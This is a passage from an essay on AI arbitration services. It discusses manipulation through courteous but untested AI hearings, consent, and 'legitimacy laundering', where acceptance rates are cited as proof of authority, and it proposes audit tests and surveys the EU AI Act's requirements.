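Companies can also disclose the wrong thing. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the researchers gave participants a notice that an AI model had generated the policy proposals from interviews with people in the study. The notice gave them no way to discover that the researchers had chosen the profiles to match a fixed result. Similarly, a dispute service could label every screen as AI-generated without mentioning that it has never checked its awards.

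The sentence about accuracy is more useful to the contractor than the one about the company's motives. If she learns that nobody has measured the error rate, she has a reason to reread her emails before the deadline. Learning that the company wants her acceptance may make her wary, but it does not tell her what to do. A company that puts the accuracy sentence next to the award, knowing that it may lead to more challenges, also shows that it cares whether parties have good reasons to accept. It would then have a good answer to Klenk's charge, whatever the effect on acceptance.

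### What deciders owe the people they judge

The best defence of this courtesy is that deciders owe people a hearing whatever the outcome. Suppose nothing the contractor could say would save her $40,000 claim, because no written order ever existed. It would still be disrespectful to reject the claim without letting her speak.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw developed this idea into a dignitary theory of due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether officials must hold a hearing before stopping a man's disability benefits, and it did so largely by weighing the risk of error against the costs. Mashaw thought this left out how a procedure treats the people who go through it. On his theory, a procedure can wrong people by denying them a part in it or leaving them unable to understand it, even if it reaches the right result. American constitutional due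 process restrains governments, not private arbitration companies, but the moral argument applies to anyone who decides other people's disputes.

If the company owes the contractor a hearing, it is hard to see how giving her one could wrong her, even if the company hopes the hearing will make her accept the award. A lender has no complaint against a man who repays a loan only to protect his reputation.

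This is a good defence of the tested hearing and of the courtesy in the untested one. It does not defend the sham hearing, because the company owes the contractor consideration of what she says and has only pretended to give it. Nor does it excuse silence about accuracy. If respect requires a company to let people understand the process that decides their claims, it presumably also requires the company to tell them that nobody has checked how well the process works, even if it has given them a hearing.

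The defence also requires a company to give people the hearing it owes them, even when this makes losers less willing to accept the outcome. The AI interview tested by Fulay and colleagues may have reduced trust somewhat in this way. A company that thought it owed people a hearing would still keep the interview or replace it with something that respected them as much, rather than drop it as a company interested only in acceptance would.

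### Whether software can show respect

Lind and Tyler think people value a hearing mainly as a sign of respect. If they are right, and software cannot respect anyone, its attentive manner may signal respect that isn't there.

One answer is that the respect comes from the people behind the software. A ramp at a courthouse entrance has no attitudes, but it expresses respect for people in wheelchairs because someone thought about their needs and spent money on them. By the same reasoning, a hearing can express a company's respect if the company designed it to catch mistakes and keeps paying for it. A hearing that the company kept only because it reduced complaints expresses much less. Claudia Mills writes that for a manipulator reasons are "causal levers", so a bad reason serves as well as a good one if it works. An optimisation program that picks sentences by their effect on challenge rates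 also uses them as causal levers.

Another answer is that respect requires a decider to be open to what a person says. Software can meet at least part of this condition if new evidence from the contractor can change its verdict. Klenk raised a more basic doubt about whether machines can even aim to show people reasons, since most could not grasp cause and effect. That doubt is weaker now that software can draft a reasoned award, but a system that produces good reasons may still not care whether the contractor understands them.

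A company can avoid misleading people without settling whether its system has feelings. The system can restate a contractor's case, as in "You claim $40,000 for drainage work finished in April," without implying that it feels anything. But "I understand how frustrating this has been for you" implies sympathy, and if the system feels nothing, the contractor's gratitude for that sympathy is misplaced. On Noggle's account, deliberately producing that gratitude to make her accept the award would be manipulative, even if the service had excellent accuracy figures.

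### What a party can lose by accepting

The dignity defence depends on a respectful hearing leaving the contractor no worse off, which may be false if the hearing persuades her not to challenge a wrong award. Suppose 20% of a service's awards against claimants are wrong, and rereading the whole file turns up proof in half of those cases. If appeals with proof always succeed, rereading gives the contractor a 10% chance of recovering $40,000, which is worth $4,000 on average for perhaps a day's work. If only 1% of the awards are wrong, the same day's work is worth $200, and she would be better off accepting the award and going back to her business.

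So the hearing may save her a wasted day or cost her thousands of dollars, and the company doesn't know which because it hasn't tested the hearing. If the awards later prove excellent, the company will have avoided doing her material harm only by luck, and it will still have been reckless.

The philosopher Sarah Buss would object that manipulation usually leaves people free to choose, and nothing stops the contractor from appealing. But the contractor would be making that choice with unwarranted confidence, which makes her less likely to get what she wants. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On Gibert's view, the contractor's complaint would depend on whether she has a right to know about the missing test. She has a strong claim to that information while she can still appeal, because it affects whether appealing is worthwhile.

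The loss is smaller in most arbitrations, where a loser can seldom appeal and may give up nothing by accepting a wrong award. She may instead be harmed in her next dispute, if she names the same service in her contracts because it treated her so well.

### Consent

The company can also point out that the contractor agreed to use its service, and her agreement does matter. People often consent to influence. For example, they go to a play expecting to be moved, and nobody thinks the actors wrong them. A party could likewise say that she prefers a considerate hearing, knows it will make a loss easier to accept, and wants that effect.

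But the contractor agreed to let an AI system decide her claim, which is different from agreeing to be influenced afterwards. Choosing the service freely wouldn't rule out manipulation either, since Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous.

Consent also requires information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers took up ordinary manipulation largely because many people think it invalidates consent, especially to medical treatment. Patients can validly agree to take an experimental drug, but only if their doctors tell them it is experimental. A party can agree to an untested adjudicator on the same condition. If the company doesn't tell her that nobody has measured the adjudicator's accuracy, her agreement doesn't cover the risk that it is inaccurate. The omission is worse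 if she chose the service because it promised to make her feel heard, since the company would then be using the same appeal to win both her consent and her acceptance of the verdict.

Two building firms of similar size might read the notice about accuracy, decide that a quick and cheap answer is worth the risk, and sign. If the losing firm accepts the award because the hearing was courteous, it has little ground to complain of manipulation. A customer has much stronger grounds if the service was in a clause of terms she had to accept and she learned about it only when her refrigerator exploded.

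## When acceptance is presented as proof of legitimacy

A company can treat every party honestly and still mislead people outside the dispute. Tribunal B, the hypothetical service, decides 80% of cases correctly and feels fair to losing parties. Suppose it asks a state regulator for permission to decide small consumer claims whether or not the customers agree to use it. Its application reports that 94% of its verdicts go unchallenged and concludes that the public has recognised its authority.

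### Legitimacy laundering

Tribunal B's application is an example of legitimacy laundering, which means presenting perceived legitimacy, gained through process features, as proof of normative legitimacy. The operator adds features that make its procedure seem fairer, such as a summary for each party to approve. It then measures how many people accept its decisions and cites that figure as proof that it has the right to decide. The first two steps are harmless in themselves, and a good operator may take both.

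The problem is the conclusion, which depends on two inferences. The first, from acceptance to perceived legitimacy, is unreliable because people leave verdicts unchallenged for many reasons. A customer who lost a $300 claim over a refrigerator may think Tribunal B had no right to decide it but still not want to spend a weekend on an appeal. Tribunal B could largely fix this problem by asking losing parties whether they think it has the right to decide.

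No survey could justify the other inference, from perceived to normative legitimacy. Everyone who lost before Tribunal B could sincerely believe it had the right to decide and still be wrong. If the allegations against the self-appointed judge in Gujarat are true, many people believed in his authority when he had none. A pleasant hearing would also win about as much acceptance for a company with no right to decide as for one with a clear right, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and acceptance would be almost no evidence of authority.

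Accepting a verdict does not give a decider authority in the way consent does on Locke's account, though a defender might equate the two. A customer who accepts has at most given up her own complaint about the verdict. She did so after Tribunal B had already exercised its power over her, and she cannot consent on behalf of future customers.

The phrase "legitimacy laundering" has no settled scholarly use, and the comparison with money laundering is imperfect. Laundered money is illicit by definition, but an operator that cites acceptance as proof of its legitimacy may still have the right to decide. For example, a court set up by a valid statute would have that right even if it made the bad argument that a satisfaction survey proved its authority.

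Legitimacy laundering differs from manipulation, which wrongs the parties. Its audience is the public or a regulator, and it can occur without deceiving any party. Suppose two building firms knowingly use an untested service and are content with the result, and the service then cites their contentment to get permission to judge consumers. The consumers have a complaint, even though the builders do not. A company that runs sham hearings but never publishes an acceptance figure manipulates the parties without laundering legitimacy. Bridget McCormack treated satisfaction with the AI Arbitrator as evidence of its quality, but this was not laundering because she was not using that satisfaction to claim a right to decide.

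### Agency laundering

The closest published concept is agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham introduced in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Their simplest example is the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a field of study without angering its teachers. She could do it herself, but she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided.

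On their definition, someone morally responsible for a matter launders her agency if she gives a person or process a causal part in it and credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This must also obscure how far she caused the result, so that she fails to account for it properly. The chair meets every condition. The committee did vote, but she had chosen it for how it would vote.

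A company can similarly use an AI adjudicator to avoid responsibility. Suppose it trains the system on old awards in which subcontractors usually lost, and the system learns to rule against them. When a subcontractor complains, the company replies that neutral software weighed her evidence, leaving out its own choice of training data. Rubel and colleagues hold people responsible only when they had some access to the relevant facts, but a company that has all its own awards could usually discover such a pattern.

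Legitimacy laundering misstates what gives anyone the right to make a decision. It differs from agency laundering, which hides who is responsible for the decision, because an operator can do it while taking full responsibility. The operator could say, "We decide these claims, we answer for every one, and 94% of our verdicts go unchallenged, so we have the right to decide them." The subcontractor would then know whom to blame, but not why the company has the right to rule on her claim.

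### The false-consciousness critique of courts

Critics made a similar accusation against American courts long before AI adjudication. In *Fourteenth Amendment and Symbolic Legality*, the psychologist Haney (1991) describes the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions as the country's "symbolic legality", the core of its beliefs about law and justice. He argues that the Court offers people ineffective due process protections in place of meaningful remedies for unequal treatment. One of his cases is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite statistical evidence of racial discrimination in how Georgia imposed the death penalty.

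In *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, the psychologist Fox (1999) thinks that research on procedural justice encourages false consciousness, a Marxist term for false beliefs that work against the interests of the people who hold them and help to keep those people at a disadvantage. According to Fox, this research draws attention to procedures that often only look fair. It also leads researchers from the finding that people care more about procedure than about outcomes to the view that people *should* do so, and then to treating a fair procedure as sufficient for justice. This is close to the faulty step in legitimacy laundering, because it infers what people are owed from what they think.

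Fox also argues that an honest judge can preside over a sham hearing. If the law leaves the judge no discretion, the hearing only leads up to "a predictable (but now more palatable) outcome". The same could happen to the contractor if the owner wrote the clause requiring written orders, then deliberately gave all his instructions orally. If the law enforced the clause anyway, an AI system that read every email perfectly would rule against her. Its verdict would apply the contract accurately, but that would not make the contract fair.

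Much of Fox's article is an argument with Tom Tyler, who has often acknowledged the danger himself. In 1986 Tyler and two colleagues wrote that leaders may find it easier to create perceived fairness than to solve problems. Tyler defends his research as neutral about whether people ought to be satisfied with the authorities. The research cannot establish whether a particular outcome was unreasonable, since a person may lose because her case has no merit.

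Fox replies that this neutrality is selective, because Tyler and his colleagues also write approvingly of procedures that let authorities make unpopular decisions without losing support. In 1996 Tyler noted that people give less weight to procedure when they judge decisions about welfare or taxes, where they already know how they will fare. He suggested that authorities could help secure compliance by explaining how they decide before people learn the outcome. Fox argues that such advice turns research into a tool for manipulation. An AI company could go further and collect its fairness ratings before it announces the verdicts.

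Others made similar points about private companies. Jerald Greenberg, who ran the experiment on pay and theft, contrasted looking fair with being fair in a 1990 study of how managers handle their reputations. MacCoun cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on con artists, who "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because people's wish for voice and dignity helps a divided society cooperate but also leaves them open to exploitation by whoever controls the procedures.

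### Replies to the critics

People are harder to pacify than the critique suggests. MacCoun reports that African Americans are about twice as likely as other Americans to have low confidence in the police, and that those with higher incomes are more likely than those with lower incomes to think the courts are biased. An experiment by Engel and two colleagues also suggests that people care about results. Participants paid 30% of their earnings as a tax that went to organisations on a list of ten, and could pay extra to have the recipients chosen by vote instead of by random draw. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it. But most of them correctly expected others to vote for recipients they also found acceptable, so Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to steer the money.

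The reply works less well for individual verdicts. Fox, citing the psychologist Ronald Cohen, notes that employees may see through a pretence of participation, but people in legal settings seldom do, because they think the decision-maker is neutral. The discrimination at issue in *McCleskey* appeared in statistics about many defendants, and a subcontractor who loses before a biased AI system has no such statistics. The company does, but the figures it publishes are unlikely to reveal a bias it has not looked for.

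Another reply is that fair treatment has value whatever the outcome, as Mashaw's dignitary theory holds. MacCoun adds that accepting what one cannot change may be healthy. Psychologists who study coping distinguish changing one's circumstances from adjusting to them, and people need to be able to do both. A contractor who has lost for good may be better off if the hearing helps her stop thinking about the drainage work. These are reasons to give her a hearing, but they don't entitle the company to cite her peace of mind as proof of legitimacy.

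Some defenders find the idea of false consciousness patronising, since it lets scholars dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as deluded. Fox takes this worry seriously but answers, following the psychologist John Jost, that psychologists routinely help people correct mistaken and harmful beliefs. The charge of legitimacy laundering avoids this dispute because it does not depend on the losing parties being mistaken. A critic of Tribunal B's application can grant that they are sensible people with good reasons to accept their verdicts, and still deny that their acceptance gives Tribunal B authority over anyone else.

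The most practical reply is that authorities need acceptance to function. Engel writes that the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule is how people feel officials or courts have treated them or those close to them. A tribunal that had to send bailiffs after every loser would be slow and expensive, and it might not be able to protect anybody. So some acceptance may well be necessary for a right to decide, since an authority that everyone ignores cannot do the job that would justify its power. But acceptance also helps an unjust authority run smoothly, so it cannot be sufficient for that right.

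### Recent theories of AI legitimacy

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that theorists writing about AI often make the same mistake of conflating legitimacy with public acceptance. Stone and Mittelstadt instead treat legitimacy as the question of why those who control automated decision systems are entitled to make such decisions.

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees with them that good performance is not authorisation, but he follows the political theorist David Beetham in defining legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to power, that others exercise it rightfully. An AI system could therefore be safe and useful but still illegitimate. He draws a comparison with social media companies, which gave far more people a chance to speak and publish, but the public still asked why a few firms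 should set the rules for speech.

Abiri makes three recommendations. Rules for powerful AI systems should come from bodies that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and regulators. Those bodies should publish the rules and the reasons for them in familiar, plain forms. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to have an impartial reviewer reconsider it within a published time, and should get a remedy if it was wrong.

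Abiri says openly that by legitimacy he means a belief, so his definition alone does not involve the faulty step. The faulty step would be to report that an AI system is legitimate in his sense and conclude that its operator has the right to decide. His wording sometimes invites this, since he also asks "by what right" AI systems govern, and nobody can answer that question by measuring how many people hold the belief.

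The difficulty is clearest where Abiri demands that review be "more than theatrical". If legitimacy were only a belief, a sham review that fooled everybody would produce as much of it as a real one. Abiri argues that audiences who recognise theatre lose confidence, which is true but gives an operator a reason to make the sham more convincing rather than to make the review real. Yet his requirements are stricter than his definition. The provider must not control which cases the reviewers may hear, the reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and their decisions must be able to lead to remedies and changes of policy. An outsider can check all of this without asking anyone how they feel, so the requirements make better sense as conditions of normative legitimacy.

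In a 2021 study that Abiri cites, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that legal form raised perceived legitimacy among respondents in China even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even for controversial policies such as the censorship of online speech. Voice, respectful treatment and neutrality had a larger effect, and these are the features an AI adjudicator can most easily imitate.

Abiri calls the abuse of such effects "legitimacy-washing", by which he means publishing rules that constrain nobody and holding consultations that give participants no voice. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who described how organisations win deference by displaying policies, training courses and review boards that change little in practice. Legitimacy laundering is broader because it includes cases where the procedure does everything the operator promises. Even if Tribunal B corrected its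 summaries whenever a party objected, that would not strengthen its application to the regulator.

Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri himself thinks such a board can legitimate *how* Meta moderates speech but cannot explain why Meta should hold that power in the first place. This distinction avoids the faulty step and applies directly to an AI adjudicator. A fair hearing improves how Tribunal B decides consumers' claims, but it doesn't explain why Tribunal B should decide them.

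Engel starts by distinguishing descriptive from prescriptive legitimacy. He says the "critical question" is whether the population considers its government legitimate, and describes managing perceptions as a classic task of government, for which officials may now use AI to tailor information to each citizen. An official who raised approval this way and then cited it as the source of his authority would be mistaking acceptance for proof of legitimacy. Engel does not make this mistake, because he is describing what keeps governments in power.

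Advocates of public participation sometimes do not specify whether they mean perceived or normative legitimacy. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, writes that participation "adds legitimacy to decisions because people trust processes they understand and influence". This is plausible as a claim about perceived legitimacy, but it does not establish normative legitimacy, because people can trust a decision that does not deserve it. The institute gives better reasons when it argues that public input can improve a project, stop one that a community rejects, and expose decision-makers to more scrutiny.

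By contrast, The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence, Transparency, and Public Decision-Making* summarises an argument that giving justifications for decisions may be enough for "perceived legitimacy", without the harms of full transparency. The goal is accurately named and the reasoning has no faulty step, but a company whose only goal is perceived legitimacy has no reason to check whether the justifications are true.

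Other writers judge legitimacy by whether people can challenge a decision. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* treats public contestability as crucial to aligning corporate uses of AI with the public interest. A critic can test for contestability by checking whether a challenge has ever changed anything. In *Beyond the Facade*, a commentary on the 2025 Paris AI summit, van Geuns (2025) complains that much participation in AI governance is a performance that doesn't affect how decisions are made. If so, attendance figures and satisfied participants are weak evidence of legitimacy, because a well-run performance would have both.

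### When citing acceptance is proper

Tribunal B could honestly cite its 94% in the application as good evidence of stability, rather than of legitimacy. When nobody challenges a verdict, both sides can stop paying lawyers. A regulator worried about crowded courts has reason to care about the lack of challenges, whatever the losers' motives.

Acceptance can also support a claim about satisfaction, though Tribunal B would do better to ask people directly and report winners' and losers' answers separately. If two services are equally accurate and properly authorised, a regulator should prefer the one that leaves people less bitter.

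A more ambitious use is to treat acceptance as one condition of legitimacy among several. Beetham's account, as Abiri summarizes it, requires that power follow rules, that people be able to justify it, and that those subject to it consent. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, likewise argues that the legitimacy of an outcome, of a procedure and of the structure behind both cannot be reduced to one another. Her paper is conceptual and has no data. She gives the example of a hiring system that is transparent and pleasant to use while one group of applicants keeps losing out, and its good procedure does not make up for those results.

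On this kind of view, an operator that cites acceptance has met at most one requirement for legitimacy and still needs evidence that it meets the others. Even that one may be unmet. If the people who lost at Tribunal B would withdraw their acceptance on learning that nobody had measured the tribunal's accuracy, it is doubtful that they gave the kind of consent a theory of legitimacy should count.

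Abiri treats public resistance as a signal that authorisation, intelligible reasons or a way to challenge decisions may be missing. Protesters can be wrong, like the firm owner who thought the arbitrator had not opened her papers, but their complaints give a regulator something specific to investigate. Customers who don't know that a system misread their receipts have no reason to protest, so the regulator gets no such lead from them.

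A regulator could apply a rule from German constitutional law to the power Tribunal B wants. As Engel explains it, German officials need authority that comes from the people through parliament, and private bodies may exercise delegated state powers only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. Tribunal B would then need a law that lets it judge customers who never agreed to it and evidence that it decides their claims unusually well, and its 94% does not meet either requirement.

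## Tests that separate earned from manufactured acceptance

Tribunal B's 94% would not persuade a careful regulator, but the company could offer better evidence. Acceptance is earned when the verdicts deserve it and losers accept them partly for that reason. To test for this, the regulator would need to know how often the verdicts are wrong, whether anything a party says can change them, and whether people who should have won object more than people who rightly lost. The results would show whether the 94% reflects earned acceptance, but even excellent results would not give Tribunal B the right to judge people without their consent.

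### Deciding a sample of cases again

The most direct test of accuracy is to have people decide some cases again without knowing the result. An outside auditor draws a random sample of finished cases and removes the verdict and everything else the system wrote. Two experienced arbitrators then read each original file and decide it separately. A verdict counts as an error if both reach the opposite result. If the auditor samples 400 cases from a large caseload and the true error rate is 20%, the measured rate will usually fall between 16% and 24%.

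The sample has to include verdicts nobody appealed, because most of a service's errors may be among them, as they were at Tribunal B.

The company can spoil this test in ways that outsiders would not notice. If it chooses the cases, it can leave out the difficult ones. If it gives the arbitrators the system's summary instead of the original emails, they will not see anything the summary omits. Arbitrators who depend on the company for future appointments may also hesitate to contradict it.

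Other AI systems are a poor substitute for human reviewers, though they would cost much less. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared AI and human graders of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three AI graders agreed with each other far more than the three human graders did. But even GPT-5.5, which came closest to the humans, produced rankings that correlated only weakly with theirs (0.33). The quality of a model's reasoning was also almost no help in telling whether its predicted outcome matched the court's. An auditor who checks only whether awards are well argued will therefore learn little about whether they reach the right result.

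### Planting cases with known answers

Two arbitrators may both overlook the same email, so the auditor also needs cases whose answers she knows in advance. She can invent a dispute in which the owner orders the drainage work in the 312th of 400 emails, then write a second version without that email. She files both versions through the normal channel under invented names, several weeks apart. If the contractor loses both times, the system missed the owner's order.

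*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) proposes turning legal requirements into obligations that designers can test. The difficulties it describes would make good planted cases. One file could depend on a law that changed after the contract was signed but before the dispute arose. In another, the evidence could be evenly balanced, so the contractor should lose because she has the burden of proof.

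Planted cases can also test the human who signs the award. The auditor inserts a wrong date or a fake citation into the draft award for an invented case and records whether the arbitrator removes it. An arbitrator who signs half of these drafts unchanged provides little protection, even if her signature reassures the parties.

A company that knows what the planted cases look like can train its system on them or send them to its most careful arbitrators. Invented files also tend to be tidier than real ones, which makes them easier to decide. A poor score therefore counts against the company more than a good score counts in its favour.

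### When the experts disagree

The two arbitrators will disagree about some cases, and the auditor cannot assume that either is always right. She can add a third arbitrator and report the unanimous and split cases separately. If all three agree on 300 of the 400 cases and the system contradicts them in 24 of those, its error rate in the unanimous cases is 8%.

In the other 100 cases, either result is defensible, so no single verdict counts as an error, but the pattern of verdicts may still count against the company. If about half of the arbitrators' votes in these cases favour owners and the system finds for owners in 80 of the 100, the system is probably biased towards owners.

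A company could try to hide errors by choosing reviewers with eccentric views, who would seldom all agree, so that the errors would be counted as split cases. The auditor should therefore choose the reviewers herself and publish how often they agreed.

### Studies that compare AI and human decisions

Agreement with human judges is an uncertain measure of an AI's accuracy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts meant to make the model act more like the judges failed. Someone who thinks judges should set sympathy aside will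 prefer the model's decisions, so its disagreement with the judges doesn't show that it was wrong.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described an experiment with a clearer standard. The task was to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. This is good evidence that AI does well on questions with definite rules, although a prepared scenario doesn't test whether a system can find the facts in hundreds of emails.

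Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. He points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want students as judges. For cases that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Agreement with people is a better measure when the law asks whether someone behaved reasonably, because the standard refers to how ordinary people should act. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 such questions and found that the models' answers generally tracked the humans'. But the participants were not judges, and a system can agree with people in general while misjudging the question that decides a particular case.

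### Whether a party's words can change the verdict

The auditor can test for a sham hearing by editing real files and running them through the system again. She first makes a decisive change, such as adding a written order to the contractor's exhibits, which should make the contractor win. She then restores the original file and changes only the presentation of the contractor's submission, making it angrier or twice as long, or moving it after the owner's. The verdict should stay the same as in the original run.

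The auditor needs both kinds of edit, because a system that ignores everyone would pass the tone test, and one that agrees with any confident claim would pass the added-order test. She also has to run the unchanged file several times, since AI systems can give different answers to identical inputs.

Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran a related test in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had split on each appeal, so no answer was clearly right. Four AI advocates of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model on different settings, picked the winners. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90%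 of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. This changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Some of these changes may be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8–11% of repeated runs even without any arguments, so the order may not have affected it at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3–5% of such runs, but swapping the order changed its verdict in 16–18% of trials.

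A bad judge can pass half of the test, as GPT-5-nano did. On that setting, it was the hardest of the 20 judges for a skilled advocate to sway, which could look like independent judgement. But it changed its answer 82% of the time when it heard only the side it had first decided against. Suttle and Lillis think it probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and was choosing partly at random.

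The experiment was also designed to separate the effect of legal content from that of style. In all eight comparisons, advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates that had not, but by small margins. The judges therefore responded to substance to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show how much style also influenced them.

The form of the hearing can also affect the verdict. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when it received the opposing argument without first seeing its earlier answer, but in 55% when it saw that answer and then the objection. A service that showed the loser a draft award and let only her reply might make the model similarly prone to reverse itself. The auditor should therefore test the hearing in the form that parties use.

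A company could prepare its system for the edits the auditor makes, or give her a different version from the one it sells. People will also have honest disagreements about the edits, since a longer submission may contain a new detail. A lawyer who doesn't know the verdicts should confirm that each rewrite preserves the substance and that each supposedly decisive change is decisive.

### Whether acceptance depends on being right

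Once the auditor knows which verdicts were wrong, she can compare how often people accepted a wrongful loss with how often they accepted a correct one. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio of acceptance. Similar rates count against the company. But the comparison needs many wrong verdicts to be reliable. A sample of 400 verdicts from Tribunal B would contain about 80 wrong ones, too few to distinguish the real gap of five percentage points between its acceptance rates from chance. She should also compare claims of similar size and difficulty, because people give up more easily on small or confusing claims.

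A company can test a single feature by assigning it at random. For example, it can ask half the parties to check a summary of their claim, and an auditor can later compare how often people in each group who wrongly lost challenge the verdict. If the summary makes these people less likely to challenge a verdict without making the verdicts more accurate, it is manufacturing acceptance.

In another test, people who lose are told the AI's error rate while they can still challenge the verdict, and their acceptance is compared with that of earlier losers who weren't told. Unlike the publicity test, this one doesn't reveal why the company added any feature. If acceptance is much lower among those who were told, the earlier losers' acceptance depended partly on not knowing the error rate.

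The auditor can use real error rates for this. If a service is wrong in 4% of delivery disputes and 25% of workmanship disputes, she can tell each person the true rate for their type of claim. Challenges should rise much more among people with workmanship claims. If they rise equally in both groups, people may be reacting to the word "error" rather than the number. If they don't rise in either group, losers may not care about accuracy, or an appeal may cost too much to be worthwhile.

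A company can game both comparisons by making appeals so slow and expensive that nearly everyone accepts the verdict. The auditor should therefore count challenges and also ask the people who lost whether they think the verdict was right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act would make companies do some, but not most, of this testing. Many of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on Springlex, Annex III, point 8(a) lists as high-risk the systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also lists systems for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration. Recital 61, which DATUREX reproduces, limits the dispute resolution systems covered to those used in proceedings with legal effects for the parties, such as proceedings that end in a binding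 award.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts judgments or small-claims decisions as high-risk and rules out the EU AI Act's exemptions for it. It does not classify a system that only transcribes hearings as high-risk, though that might change if the system also summarised the key arguments for the judge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a human signature does not change the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. Those guidelines date from May 2026 and will not be binding even in their final form, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The Act covers providers outside the EU that put a system on the EU market.

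The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. The provider must state that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A company could report how often its system agrees with past awards, without any blind re-decision, planted cases or review of unappealed verdicts. The instructions are for whoever operates the system, so a company that runs its own would be writing them for its own staff, and Article 15 does not require it to tell the contractor how often the system is wrong.

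The part of Article 15 closest to the voice test requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. A verdict that changes with the order of the submissions looks like such an inconsistency. Checking that a decisive new fact changes the verdict would be a sensible way to show accuracy, but the article doesn't require it.

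Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to defer to it, and override it. Recital 61 adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Neither requires anyone to measure how often the human catches a mistake. Planted drafts would measure this.

Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This might cover a sham hearing that persuades someone to abandon a valid $40,000 claim, though probably not a polite, truthful but untested hearing. The ban doesn't require companies to compare acceptance between people who rightly lost and people who wrongly lost, or before and after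 disclosure. But a regulator could use such comparisons as evidence, because they help estimate how many people would otherwise have challenged the verdict.

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties in Articles 14 and 15 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

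Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, these duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But a private arbitration service that launches before December 2027 and makes no significant design changes might never have to declare its accuracy. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

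### The comparison with human courts

Defenders of AI adjudication can object that courts seldom face such tests. Outsiders do not normally re-decide judges' unappealed rulings, and judges might do poorly if they did. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study in which favourable parole rulings became rarer during a session and recovered after meal breaks, though other researchers have disputed that analysis. It also cites a 2018 study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. If only AI systems have to prove their accuracy, parties may be left with human decision-makers who are worse.

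Human performance is the standard for AI systems to meet, and an auditor can compare the two by giving both the same files. A regulator might reasonably accept slightly less accurate verdicts from an AI system if the alternative is waiting two years for a court to hear a $300 claim.

But courts aren't put through these tests, partly because testing them is expensive. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how, as government agencies' work became too technical for outsiders to judge, American law increasingly checked it through "procedural proxies for substantive review", such as records and stated reasons. The paper proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. This is affordable because one evaluation can often cover many decisions.

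The same reasoning applies to private services. If two arbitrators each spend two hours on each of 400 files at $400 an hour, the audit costs $640,000. That is $6.40 a case for a system that decides 100,000 claims a year. The same audit of a judge who decides 500 cases a year would take 800 file reviews, more than the number of cases she decided.

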